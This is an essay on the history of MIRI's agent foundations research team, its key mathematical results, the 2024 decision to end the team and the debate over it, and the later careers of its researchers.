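# Where MIRI's agent foundations researchers went, and what their dispersal did to the work

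## Agent foundations research and the team MIRI built

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what agents are and how they reason, decide, trust and change themselves. An agent here is anything that picks actions in pursuit of a goal. Researchers study the subject to make advanced AI safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, employed a small agent foundations team for about ten years and parted with it at the end of June 2024. The researchers carried on with grants and donations, and at least three of them now belong to a new team at a nonprofit called Resolution.

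### How MIRI came to the subject

According to MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organisation in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, in the belief that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this belief was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue goals that are good for people. It then spent years building communities concerned with the risk of human extinction and running a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit.

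In early 2013 MIRI gave up most of that for mathematics. Its strategy for the year (MIRI, 2013) gave several varied reasons. Institutes at Oxford and Cambridge had taken up public outreach, and they had more prestige than MIRI. Good research on AI strategy was hard to buy because so few people could do it. Yudkowsky had done more than anyone on the technical side of "Friendly AI", the name at the time for an AI that keeps humane values while it improves itself. And mathematicians can take an interest in a well-defined problem without sharing any of MIRI's worries. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, had commented on one draft within hours of its release. In *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a transcript from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, a MIRI leader added that technical progress had to start right away because no one else was going to make any.

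Most of these are reasons why MIRI should do the mathematics, if anyone should. At the end of 2014, Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein argued that someone should, in a research agenda titled *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014). They held that no amount of testing could justify trust in a machine whose plans might go beyond anything its programmers had imagined. People would also need to know exactly what problem the machine was solving. They drew an analogy with chess, which Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no mechanism could play, since no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. Claude Shannon's idealised solution of 1950 searches a tree of all possible moves and works backwards. It is far too slow to run, but without trees and backtracking it is hard to explain why any practical chess program should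 play well. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar idealised solution for intelligence in general.

They conceded that practice often comes before theory, and claimed only that some theory has to come first where mistakes can kill people. Much depends on how long the theory takes, and in 2014 they could write about smarter-than-human AI as something likely to be decades away.

MIRI later renamed the agenda "agent foundations" to distinguish it from a second agenda on machine learning, according to a July 2016 note on MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). MIRI planned to spend about half of its researchers' time on the second agenda, according to its *New paper* (2016), so even then its researchers did not work only on agent foundations.

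### A program inside its own world

*Embedded Agency*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant (2019), recasts the whole agenda as the single problem of describing an agent who is part of the world she reasons about and whom that world can change. The paper begins with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sits outside the game, can hold all of it in mind, and affects it only by pressing buttons. Most theories of rational choice describe agents like him. The embedded agent, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She is smaller than that world and made of the same stuff, and her own decision is one more fact about it.

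In a small example of the problem, a program has to take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and its only goal is money. Its world is a second program that pays out whatever the first one takes, and the first program can read the code of both. It spends a long time searching for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the five I get *x*, and if I take the ten I get *y*". If it finds such a proof with *x* larger than *y*, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Given enough time to search, it always takes the five, even though it would get more money by taking the ten.

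To see why, let *P* be the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". Suppose that a proof of *P* exists. The program will find it, compare 5 with 0, and take the five. But that makes *P* true. The program took the five and got 5, and the half about the ten holds trivially, because in logic an "if" with a false condition counts as true. So if *P* is provable, *P* is true, and the program can prove this much from its own code. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, does the rest. Writing □ for "it is provable that", the theorem runs

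□(□*P* → *P*) → □*P*

or in words: if one can prove that a proof of *P* would make *P* true, then one can prove *P*. So the proof exists after all, and the program finds it and takes the smaller bill.

More reasoning does not help, since the program has made no error in logic. It lacks a sound way to work out what would happen if it did something it can prove it will not do. Using probabilities leads to a similar problem, because an agent certain that it will not take an action has to divide by zero to calculate the action's consequences.

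Demski and Garrabrant place this puzzle under decision theory, which for an embedded agent means defining what it is to choose the best action when the agent is part of the world it is acting on. Their second area, embedded world-models, is about how an agent can reason well about a world too large for it to model in full, so that the full truth is never among its hypotheses. Robust delegation is the problem of building, or becoming, a more intelligent successor that still serves the original goals. Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping an agent's own parts, including any searches it runs, from working towards goals of their own. The four areas overlap heavily, and Demski and Garrabrant treat them as different views of a single problem.

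### The public results

The best-known results came out between 2015 and 2021. The earliest deals with players who can read each other's code. In the game of Matching Pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. If both players are programs and each tries to predict the other by running it, neither ever finishes. In *Reflective Oracles* (August 2015), Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano avoided this problem with an imaginary device called an oracle. It answers questions such as "is this program more than 50% likely to output 1?" and may answer at random when the chance is exactly 50%. If a program asks the oracle what it is about to do and then does the opposite, the oracle can answer at random, which avoids a contradiction. They proved that such oracles exist, and that agents who share one and each maximise their own payoff will play a Nash equilibrium,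 in which no player gains by switching strategy alone. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) builds on this idea to give a class of strategies with which players can learn to play close to an equilibrium, though it leaves open why they would all have the same oracle.

*Logical Induction* (September 2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Soares and Jessica Taylor, is about being unsure of things that one could in principle work out, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this kind of doubt, because a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of every such fact as of 1 + 1 = 2. The paper treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true. Its criterion is, roughly, that no trading strategy that a reasonably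 fast program could carry out should be able to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The researchers found an algorithm that meets this criterion. Among other things, it learns to give about 10% to "this digit is a 7" for far-off digits, and to trust its future beliefs over its present ones. They called the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", since the guarantees hold only in the long run and the algorithm wastes its resources.

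Under functional decision theory, an agent treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would yield the best outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) illustrate this in *Functional Decision Theory* with two people who reason identically and must choose, in separate rooms, whether to cooperate. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. Defecting pays an extra $1,000 whatever the other person does, so an agent who considers only what its act causes will defect, and so will its twin. A functional decision theorist cooperates because the same reasoning is running in both rooms.

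The last two results are mainly Garrabrant's. A Cartesian frame is a table with an agent's possible acts as rows, the possible states of its environment as columns, and the resulting world in each cell. The same world yields many such tables, depending on where one draws the line around the agent, and the theory describes how they relate, for example when a sales department counts as an agent within a company. Garrabrant put the framework online in 2020, and *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) presented part of it to philosophers in September 2021. That same month, *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) gave a way to infer temporal order from probabilities without the fixed list of variables that Judea Pearl's standard method starts from.

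Nobody builds AI with any of this, and MIRI did not expect them to. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) described the aim as "deconfusion", which roughly means becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. By that standard, logical induction was a success, because a few years earlier nobody could write down any sensible way to assign probabilities to mathematical facts. The standard is awkward for outsiders to apply, and Soares admitted that the case for the work rested mostly on abstract arguments, with few demonstrations to back them up.

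### The 2017 programme and the nondisclosure policy

In 2017 MIRI opened a different line of research alongside agent foundations. It grew out of ideas from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares, and involved writing software, much of it in the programming language Haskell, to test intuitions about alignment. One theme was finding new foundations for optimisation that people could understand from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent, the method used to train modern neural networks. Soares saw the work as a new way to attack the same confusions as agent foundations. But MIRI had to recruit good engineers for it, whereas agent foundations had needed what Soares called a "relatively atypical" kind of mathematician. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reports a target of ten new research staff by the end of 2019 and the hiring of Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer. In December 2020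 Soares judged the programme largely a failure.

In November 2018, MIRI introduced a policy alongside the new directions that it called "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them. Soares worried that a real understanding of how to build alignable AI might also help people build more powerful AI, and that it is very hard to tell in advance which insights will do so. Researchers with this concern in mind were avoiding whole areas of thought, and they reported thinking more freely in closed rooms. Writing up results also took time, and most of the audience did not share MIRI's questions. Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks, since recruits, donors and outside researchers would have less information about MIRI's work, and MIRI would get less feedback.

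The policy hid the technical content of the 2017 programme, but it is harder to say how much agent foundations work it hid. *Embedded Agency* had come out around the time of the announcement, and Cartesian frames and finite factored sets followed in the next three years, so the team kept publishing. Public progress in 2018 nonetheless fell short of Garrabrant's forecasts. Embedded world-models scored 1 ("limited") against a forecast of 3 ("modest"), decision theory 2 against 3, and robust delegation 1 against 2. MIRI explained that more of the year's research had stayed private than Garrabrant expected, and warned against reading the scores as a measure of overall progress. It did not say how much of the private research belonged to each programme. In the same review, MIRI mentioned a Bayesian version of logical induction by Sam Eisenstat and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen that nobody had yet written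 up. The published work therefore shows only part of what the team did before 2024, and any comparison with what its members have done since starts from an incomplete baseline.

### Who belonged to the team

MIRI's first two full-time hires for this research were Fallenstein and Soares, who had both attended its workshops in 2013. MIRI dated the start of its "Friendly AI team" to their hiring in March 2014. Soares later moved into the leadership. Eisenstat and Marcello Herreshoff joined from Google in March 2017 (MIRI, 2017). According to MIRI's undated staff page, *Our Team*, Benson-Tilsen joined that June, and the full-time research staff included Fallenstein, Garrabrant, Eisenstat, Benson-Tilsen and Demski. Garrabrant was the research lead for agent foundations by the time of the 2018 review. The team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, and MIRI did not try to expand it.

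The names on papers are a less reliable guide. *Logical Induction* lists Benson-Tilsen under MIRI in September 2016, nine months before the staff page does, because Benson-Tilsen worked on the paper as a collaborator before joining the staff. Taylor and Critch are also listed under MIRI on that paper but are missing from the staff page, which is labeled incomplete.

MIRI's staff were never the only people doing this kind of research. The staff page lists Stuart Armstrong and Vanessa Kosoy separately, as research associates with positions elsewhere. Alex Appel, a contractor and summer intern, wrote several of the decision theory posts that MIRI counted in its 2018 review. Paul Christiano was at UC Berkeley when the reflective oracles paper he co-wrote appeared, and Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild, who worked with Garrabrant on Cartesian frames, were at UC Irvine.

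When MIRI announced the parting in its newsletter, it identified the team's members only as "Scott Garrabrant and others". abramdemski's *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024) shows that Demski was also a member. In May 2026 MIRI's *Team* page no longer listed Garrabrant, Demski or Benson-Tilsen, but it still listed Eisenstat and Fallenstein under "Research". Fallenstein had helped to start the 2017 programme and might have stayed on at MIRI without belonging to the agent foundations team in 2024. Eisenstat may still have worked at MIRI, or the page may have been out of date. The researchers' own accounts are better evidence on that than the website.

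## Why MIRI ended the team, and the objections

MIRI's leaders ended the team because they no longer expected its research to produce much before someone builds smarter-than-human AI. They had dropped another research programme for a similar reason in 2020, and by 2024 they had placed their remaining hope in governments. MIRI could probably have afforded to keep the team, so the case for ending it depends on whether the leaders were right about the research.

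### From December 2020 to June 2024

In 2020 MIRI dropped its 2017 programme, a mostly secret, engineering-heavy search for new foundations for AI. Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Soares could not tell whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Slow progress was part of the trouble. Soares argued that alignment researchers are working under a deadline, so when a project moves too slowly they do better to give it up and look for one that could still shape the first AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks).

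Agent foundations had no part in this failure. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced cuts only to the newer directions. In the strategy update, MIRI named infra-Bayesianism and Garrabrant's Cartesian frames as its two most interesting pieces of public work that year. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel about reasoning when the truth may not be among one's hypotheses. MIRI was also considering becoming a home for many research approaches, which would have suited the team well. But the argument from the deadline was not specific to the 2017 programme. Agent foundations was older, and nobody expected to build an AI directly out of its results, so anyone who accepted the argument would eventually have to ask whether it applied to agent foundations too.

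MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan. It gave smaller-scale support to agent foundations and to what remained of the 2017 work, debated with other researchers, and published its leaders' bleak views of the situation. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no "way out through hard work alone". MIRI did not try to enlarge the team in these years, which in hindsight looks like the first sign that the team would end.

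Then ChatGPT came out, and the public began to talk about human extinction. MIRI announced Malo Bourgon as its new chief executive in October 2023, and in January 2024 he published a new strategy with three objectives: to secure an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, to explain the danger to a broad audience, and to do research. He expected policy and communications to rank above research from then on. But he also promised in the same post that MIRI would continue its alignment research and expand the research team, so a reader in January could reasonably have thought the agent foundations team would stay.

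Demski, who posts as abramdemski, later recalled that the process leading to MIRI's decision to end the team had taken up much of the research time in the first half of 2024. On 29 May, MIRI published a communications strategy whose stated aim was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI now ranked technical alignment research below policy, communications and "technical governance", meaning research on how to regulate AI in practice. On 14 June, MIRI told its newsletter's readers that it and the team would be "parting ways" at the end of the month, though Demski described the team as "eliminated".

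### The leadership's argument

The announcement is short on reasons. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and "sponsored" the team, AI had advanced quickly, and they had grown more and more pessimistic that this type of work would yield significant results in time. Read together with the January strategy, it suggests an argument with three premises:

1. Agent foundations research is very unlikely to yield significant results before someone builds smarter-than-human AI.
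2. An international halt is unlikely too, but it is now a better hope than a technical solution.
3. MIRI should put its effort where its leaders have the most hope.

Evidence on the first premise comes from a poll in the autumn of 2023, in which MIRI asked most of its researchers when AGI would arrive. The median answer was 9 years and the mean 14.6, with one outlier at 52. According to the strategy post, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some people at MIRI more than they expected. That fits the announcement's explanation that rapid progress in AI changed the leaders' minds.

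I doubt that rapid AI progress was the main reason MIRI ended the team, though. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, recalls that various people there had moved to median forecasts between 2030 and 2040 as early as 2016 or 2017, and that their forecasts have not jumped around much since. The poll's figure of nine years from 2023 gives 2032, which is inside that range. The people Bensinger had in mind may not be the ones who answered the poll, but if the two groups are at all alike, the forecast date had hardly changed. The time left had shrunk from roughly 13 to 23 years in 2017 to about eight by mid-2024. On this reading, the team used up much of the time it had, and its sponsors had not seen enough research progress to expect success in the years remaining.

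Soares and Yudkowsky also held a stronger view, which Bourgon mentions only in a footnote. They thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence, but should first make people smarter, for instance by "uploading" (running a copy of a human brain on a computer), and let the smarter people solve alignment. Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that this civilisation would not get to alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work, and that it cannot tell real alignment work from bogus work. A commenter copied his post beneath the MIRI strategy on the forum LessWrong.

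The first premise could mean that the researchers are too slow for the time available, or that they would fail even with plenty of time. Only the first claim appears in the June announcement, and the difference matters a great deal for the objections. Soares may not have held the second claim as firmly as Yudkowsky did. Soares had earlier written that alignment was probably not much harder than other sciences people have mastered, and that what discouraged him was that nobody seemed to be working on the hard parts.

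MIRI supported the second premise with events from 2023. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking everyone present for their probability of doom. These events are good evidence that people in power had become willing to listen, but much weaker evidence that rival governments would sign and enforce a treaty. Bourgon acknowledged that such efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but wrote that every other plan seemed worse. MIRI was therefore comparing options that all seemed unlikely to work, and it gave no probabilities for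 them.

The third premise seems sensible for a small nonprofit. Bourgon wanted MIRI to drop any belief or strategy that turned out to be wrong, however closely people associated it with MIRI. But the three premises together do not justify ending the team. The January strategy still included research as an objective, and in December 2024 MIRI was still supporting some alignment work. An organisation can rank research third and still employ a handful of mathematicians. The case for letting them go also requires the premise that they were a poor use of even the reduced sum MIRI was willing to spend on research.

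The announcement gives no argument for this. It cites no result the team had failed to reach and no forecast it had missed. In 2020, Soares had at least offered three possible explanations for the other programme's failure. The first commenter under the newsletter on LessWrong asked for a post-mortem on agent foundations.

### The alternatives and the money

MIRI's senior leaders considered keeping the team in some form, either by giving it different research to do or by making it an independent group with MIRI as its fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives and administers money for a project with no charitable status of its own. Donors would have given money that MIRI could spend only on the team. MIRI compared this to its arrangement with AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. It reported that parting ways "made the most sense" and gave no reason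 for rejecting either alternative.

MIRI may have ended the team rather than reorient it because its members were better suited to the research they were already doing. Demski wrote that several people, some of them at MIRI, had advised him to continue roughly the same research rather than switch to something else. If colleagues thought the same of the other members, reorienting the team would have meant moving specialists from the work they did best to work at which they might be ordinary.

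The rejection of fiscal sponsorship is more puzzling, because it would have required little from MIRI besides administration. Politics is one possible explanation. A commenter on the newsletter observed that MIRI could be more controversial without the team, and that the team could more easily raise money from people who dislike MIRI's politics. Another possibility is that the researchers preferred to leave once they knew how little hope MIRI's leaders had for their work. I put some weight on both, but these are guesses.

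A shortage of money is a weaker explanation. MIRI (2024) reported that December that it had spent between $5.4 million (in 2022) and $7.7 million (in 2020) a year from 2019 to 2023. It projected spending of $5.6 million for 2024 and between $6.5 million and $7 million for 2025. It expected to finish 2024 with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, and had not run a formal fundraiser since 2019. An organisation in financial trouble does not usually plan to raise its spending by about a million dollars the year after it parts with a team. MIRI was also hiring, but only for communications and technical governance.

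MIRI's finances looked somewhat worse in June than in December. MIRI tries to keep at least two years of spending in reserve, and earlier in 2024 it had expected to fall below that level by the end of the year. It stayed above because it spent less than planned and the stock market did well. MIRI has not said what the team cost. If, for illustration, the team had five members at $250,000 each, including all expenses, keeping it would have added $1.25 million to the 2025 budget, for a total of about $8 million, and the $16 million in reserve would have lasted two years instead of nearly two and a half. On those numbers, MIRI could have kept the theorists and still hired the new people, though its reserves would have been right at the two-year minimum. Under the fiscal sponsorship plan, the team's own donors would have funded it, without drawing on MIRI's reserves.

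Donors supplied much of MIRI's reserves in 2020 and 2021, when it was mainly known for alignment research. In 2020 alone, Open Philanthropy gave it $4.38 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grantmaker, gave $903,000. By the end of 2024, MIRI admitted that it did not know how many of its earlier research donors would pay for communications and policy. That uncertainty might lead a cautious manager to save money for the untested strategy, so finances may have had some influence on the decision. But MIRI did not give money as a reason, and there is no sign in the figures that it was hiding a financial motive.

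### What is a pause for?

MIRI wants governments to pause AI development, which would give researchers more time. One reader of the MIRI newsletter asked why, in that case, MIRI would not at least act as fiscal sponsor for research on the problems it thinks someone must solve. The reader anticipated the answer that smarter people should solve them, and replied that even if the plan was to pause and raise genetically enhanced children, one would surely want to give those children as much earlier work as possible. Another participant in the thread argued that the value of a delay is its length multiplied by the rate at which researchers gain insights into alignment, so a year's delay is worth little if nobody does useful research in that year.

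Bensinger replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and would probably sponsor more, but that its leaders "didn't have enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations in particular" to keep supporting it themselves. Bensinger added in parentheses that the field's existence was net-positive. This appears to be Bensinger's own opinion, though people sometimes read it as the leadership's. The parenthesis is in the first person, and Bensinger's profile states that comments there are personal views unless marked otherwise.

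The reply states the missing premise about this particular team but gives no evidence for it. Bensinger described MIRI as open to both alignment work and other work, whether it might have a high expected value with a pause or without one. Nobody in the thread answered when someone asked what alignment work would qualify, and whether "high" meant high by anybody's standards or only by MIRI's unusually demanding ones.

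Bensinger has written that a well-designed pause might, with luck, give humanity "quite a few decades". Theorists who are too slow for an eight-year deadline might still meet a forty-year one, so the reason in the June announcement is much weaker in the future that MIRI is trying to bring about. The leaders can still rely on the stronger premise that people of ordinary intelligence will fail however long they have. The value of today's theory would then depend on how much it helped their enhanced successors, who might build on it as Newton built on Kepler, or might find it quicker to start from scratch. I don't see how anyone could be confident either way, and agent foundations research is cheap compared with most AI spending.

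A better answer for MIRI is that the product of delay and insight describes the whole world's effort, so no single organisation has to work on both factors. If MIRI is good at lengthening the delay, it can leave the research to others, including the people it had just let go, who meant to continue. This works only if someone pays them. The reader who raised the objection also asked how Garrabrant, Demski and the rest would support themselves, and in August 2024 Demski had been out of a job for over a month and had no grant.

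Another participant in the thread had drafted an open letter urging MIRI to keep the team, arguing that the theory should be ready for a possible period in which AI systems could help develop it. The participant never published the letter, after talking to the team and deciding that it would be healthier in an institution of its own, but the argument applies whoever employs the researchers. Bensinger is sceptical of plans like this because an AI that is limited enough to trust and still clever enough to be very useful for alignment might not exist, and people would struggle to check its answers. Agent foundations looks like a partial exception to the second worry, since much of it consists of theorems, and a computer can check a proof. But a computer can't certify that a theorem's definition of trust or agency is the one that matters for safety. That judgment requires people who have thought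 about the subject for years, and the team was one of the few groups of such people.

### Was MIRI better at research?

Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, disagreed with the strategy, and MIRI printed the dissent in a footnote to the January post. Thiergart accepted that communications and policy work could help in the short term, but saw research as MIRI's greater comparative advantage over the medium to long term. Thiergart thought that scientific advisers to governments, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies needed strong technical arguments about the risk, ideally backed by experiments, and that these were scarcer than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. Over the next one to three years, Thiergart also expected more from persuading AI companies and building a consensus among researchers than from hoping for regulation.

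Thiergart wanted more empirical researchers and more technical work to support regulation, such as how to write safety standards around measurable things. The footnote mentions agent foundations as experience that MIRI could draw on for theoretical frameworks, which isn't quite a defense of the team. The proposal is close to the reoriented team that the leaders considered and then decided against. MIRI did take up part of it. By June 2024, its technical governance team was commenting on draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency.

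The argument about comparative advantage still seems to me a good one. MIRI had spent about ten years on this kind of mathematics and about one on public outreach. Even a reader who was delighted by the new strategy wondered whether MIRI's staff could switch to persuading policymakers, since MIRI had perhaps recruited them for their technical knowledge and their optimism about solving alignment. MIRI responded by hiring different people. That addresses the skills problem, but it means the new strategy made little use of what had been distinctive about MIRI, apart from its leaders and reputation.

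### Were the leaders too sure?

Other critics disputed the pessimism itself. One commenter on the January strategy thought that someone might solve technical alignment within ten years. The commenter estimated that only about 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to the problem, and many of them started from similar assumptions, so their failure so far was weak evidence that the problem was hopeless. Late nineteenth-century physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they were committed to the idea of absolute rest, and the difficulty disappeared when Einstein abandoned that idea. Until it is complete, conceptual progress often looks like one person working alone on something strange.

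This argument has some merit, and it applies to agent foundations better than to most research, because deconfusion is supposed to come in jumps. But Einstein, Newton and Darwin all succeeded. A fair sample would also include everyone who worked on strange ideas alone and never finished, most of whom are not famous enough to cite. The commenter also wanted researchers who didn't share MIRI's assumptions, which the commenter thought were partly wrong. A team that MIRI's leaders had set up and sponsored is not an obvious place to find such researchers. So the argument is a better case for spending more on new theorists than for keeping these ones.

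Wei Dai, whose work on decision theory influenced the field early on, had argued in 2011 that humanity should enhance its intelligence before attempting alignment. MIRI disagreed, and Dai attributed this to overconfidence that it could quickly solve both AI and alignment. Dai now objected that MIRI had come to agree with the plan but was probably overconfident that alignment was hard. Dai found it implausible that anyone could be so certain about the difficulty this far ahead.

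Dai's own estimates are interesting here. Dai put the chance of doom from a failure of alignment at about one half, and the chance of doom if alignment succeeds at about one half as well, counting as doom any future that loses most of its potential value. Together these make

0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75

or three chances in four of a terrible outcome. Dai thought that more than enough to justify something like a pause. On these numbers one can campaign for a pause and still think that alignment research has an even chance of mattering, so the new strategy did not require MIRI's leaders to lose hope in research. Dai also worried about credibility. If MIRI staked its case on the difficulty of alignment and then researchers made progress, or appeared to, nobody would listen when it tried to raise other risks.

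The commenter orthonormal answered that MIRI should say what it believes and lose credibility if it turns out to be wrong. A MIRI staff member agreed, and admitted they would be much less keen on government intervention if the premise about alignment were false. I think that is an honest answer to the worry about credibility. It does not address the complaint about overconfidence, which is the one relevant to the team. If the leaders were even moderately unsure how hard alignment is, funding a small group of experienced theorists was a cheap way to guard against being wrong.

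One commenter thought MIRI had done net harm by "giving up", since it discouraged young people who might have gone on to solve the problem. Another commenter, who had also found the news demoralising but meant to keep working anyway, replied that people should do what they think works and not feign hope to trick others into trying.

Nobody at MIRI seems to think the team was a mistake. MIRI praised the team's "stellar work" in its June announcement. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee speaking only for himself, later called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and thought many of its ideas had become basic to how people in AI discuss agency. By contrast, he thought the research push of 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing, though it had been the right bet. Someone could hold these views and still favor ending the team, because a good bet isn't always worth renewing. But they make it harder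 to work out what Soares and Yudkowsky had hoped to see from the team by 2024 and had not seen.

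## Where the researchers went

Most of MIRI's former theorists still do research, and at least five of them still work on agent foundations. Those who left one at a time before 2024 mostly moved to other subjects, while most of the last team continued to work on agent foundations. Enough public information is available to trace what nine people did after leaving.

| Name | Role at MIRI | Year of leaving | Next position | Subject of work now |
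|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Critch | Research fellow | 2017 | Research scientist, UC Berkeley | Runs an AI company; some research on game theory and AI risk |
| Jessica Taylor | Research fellow | Unknown, after September 2016 | Independent writer | Philosophy, mathematics, some decision theory |
| Evan Hubinger | Research fellow | 2023 | Safety researcher, Anthropic | AI safety, in theory and experiment |
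| Vanessa Kosoy | Research associate, never on staff | No clear date | Research lead, CORAL | Mathematical theory of learning agents |
| Alex Appel | Contractor and summer intern | Unknown | Researcher, CORAL | Mathematical theory of learning agents |
| Scott Garrabrant | Research lead, agent foundations | 2024 | Independent researcher | Agent foundations, at Resolution |
| Abram Demski | Researcher | 2024 | Independent researcher | Agent foundations, at Resolution |
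| Sam Eisenstat | Researcher | Probably 2026 | Researcher, Resolution | Agent foundations, at Resolution |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | Researcher | Probably 2024 | Founder, Berkeley Genomics Project | Human intelligence enhancement |

### A university, an AI company and a blog

Critch, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, was a research fellow at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and then joined the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which the computer scientist Stuart Russell directs at UC Berkeley. At CHAI, Critch continued earlier MIRI work on open-source game theory, the study of players who can read each other's code, and took up more practical subjects, such as how several parties could jointly own an AI system.

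Critch held the university job full-time for about four years. In 2021 Critch co-founded Encultured AI, a company that now does business as HealthcareAgents, and has run it full-time since spring 2022, leaving about one day a week for CHAI.

Critch also spends a couple of hours a week advising the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and designed the system it uses to turn the judgments of several recommenders into grants. The fund is one of the main donors in this small field. It has paid for some of Kosoy's work, and it offered to match the first $1.6 million donated in *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*. There is no public record of Critch's part in either decision, but Critch may now affect agent foundations more through how the fund divides its money than through research.

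Hubinger came to MIRI from OpenAI and stayed for three years, then joined Anthropic as a safety researcher in early 2023. At MIRI, Hubinger was best known for work on what happens when training an AI produces a system that runs searches of its own, the problem Demski and Garrabrant classed under subsystem alignment. Hubinger had no complaint against MIRI and reported no real change of mind about AI safety. Hubinger found language models increasingly alarming, saw a lot to do to understand them, and wanted to be nearer to where people were building them. At Anthropic, Hubinger planned to divide the time between theory and experiment.

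Hubinger and MIRI's leaders were similarly pessimistic but chose different gambles. Hubinger thought that Anthropic's work on stronger models did real harm by adding to the competition between companies. But someone who expects things to go badly has reason to take gambles that could turn out very well or very badly, and Hubinger counted building the best models to study their safety as one of these. MIRI's leaders gambled on a treaty instead. When a reader asked for criticism of MIRI, Hubinger wished only that it would hire more researchers, and thought its standards for hiring were too high.

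Hubinger remained a MIRI research associate after the move. Kosoy, who held the same title, said it meant receiving money from MIRI without being an employee or knowing anything about its internal workings. Anthropic paid Hubinger a salary, so the title may have meant very little in that case.

Taylor, another co-author of *Logical Induction*, still thinks about agent foundations, but as one interest among many. Taylor's profile on the forum LessWrong gives no current employer and no date for leaving MIRI. The subjects it lists include decision theory and "naturalized agency", roughly the study of agents as parts of the natural world, alongside social epistemology, decentralised networks and programming languages. Taylor published twenty posts between June 2024 and January 2026, on subjects including quantum mechanics, consciousness, theism and the year's AI predictions. Perhaps three of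 them are close to what MIRI's team studied: one about measuring intelligence and working out an agent's goals, one about how far goals depend on intelligence, and one about agents who in effect blackmail themselves.

### Kosoy's laboratory

Kosoy, by contrast, has built an organisation, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), around a single programme. This programme, which Kosoy calls the learning-theoretic agenda, uses the mathematics of machine learning to describe what an agent can learn and do with limited data and computing power. Kosoy hopes to prove that a given method of alignment works, under assumptions anyone can inspect.

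In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated request for donations that raised nothing, Kosoy named CORAL's two members, Kosoy and Alex Appel, and asked for money to hire a third. They had spent about $400,000 in the previous year, or roughly $200,000 per researcher with all costs included. The money came from the British government's research agency ARIA, a donor lottery, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and MIRI.

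MIRI's name on that list is surprising, given its leaders' view of theory. MIRI paid Kosoy directly, not the group, and the request does not date the payment. But in mid-2024 ALTER (2024), an Israeli nonprofit where Kosoy directs AI research, was still looking forward to ARIA's new funding. If ARIA's money came after that, the year in question ended after MIRI had announced its parting with the agent foundations team. MIRI may therefore have paid one outside theorist at about the time it let its own theorists go, though the payment could also have come a few months earlier.

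ALTER reported in the same update that it was splitting off the learning-theoretic work. The separation may not have gone very far. In 2025 Kosoy was research lead at CORAL, director of AI research at ALTER and a doctoral student at the Technion, a university in Haifa, and described the research in all three places as the same. Kosoy probably needed so many affiliations because there are few ordinary jobs in this subject. Kosoy had also offered to train newcomers through an agent foundations track in the training programme MATS in 2023, and asked in early 2025 who might want a mentorship programme.

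The group did find another researcher. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, October 2026) lists CORAL as an affiliation for both. The paper is a good example of what the laboratory is for. In a "bandit" problem, named after slot machines, a learner repeatedly picks one of several arms, sees an outcome and collects a reward. Learning theory is easiest when one of the learner's hypotheses describes the world completely. That condition fails if the world contains other agents as complicated as the learner. Suppose Alice and Bob each try to learn the other's strategy from some class of strategies. The strategy that learns well against everything in the class may not belong to it. If Alice plays a strategy in the class, Bob may have to play one outside it, and then none of Alice's hypotheses describes Bob's strategy.

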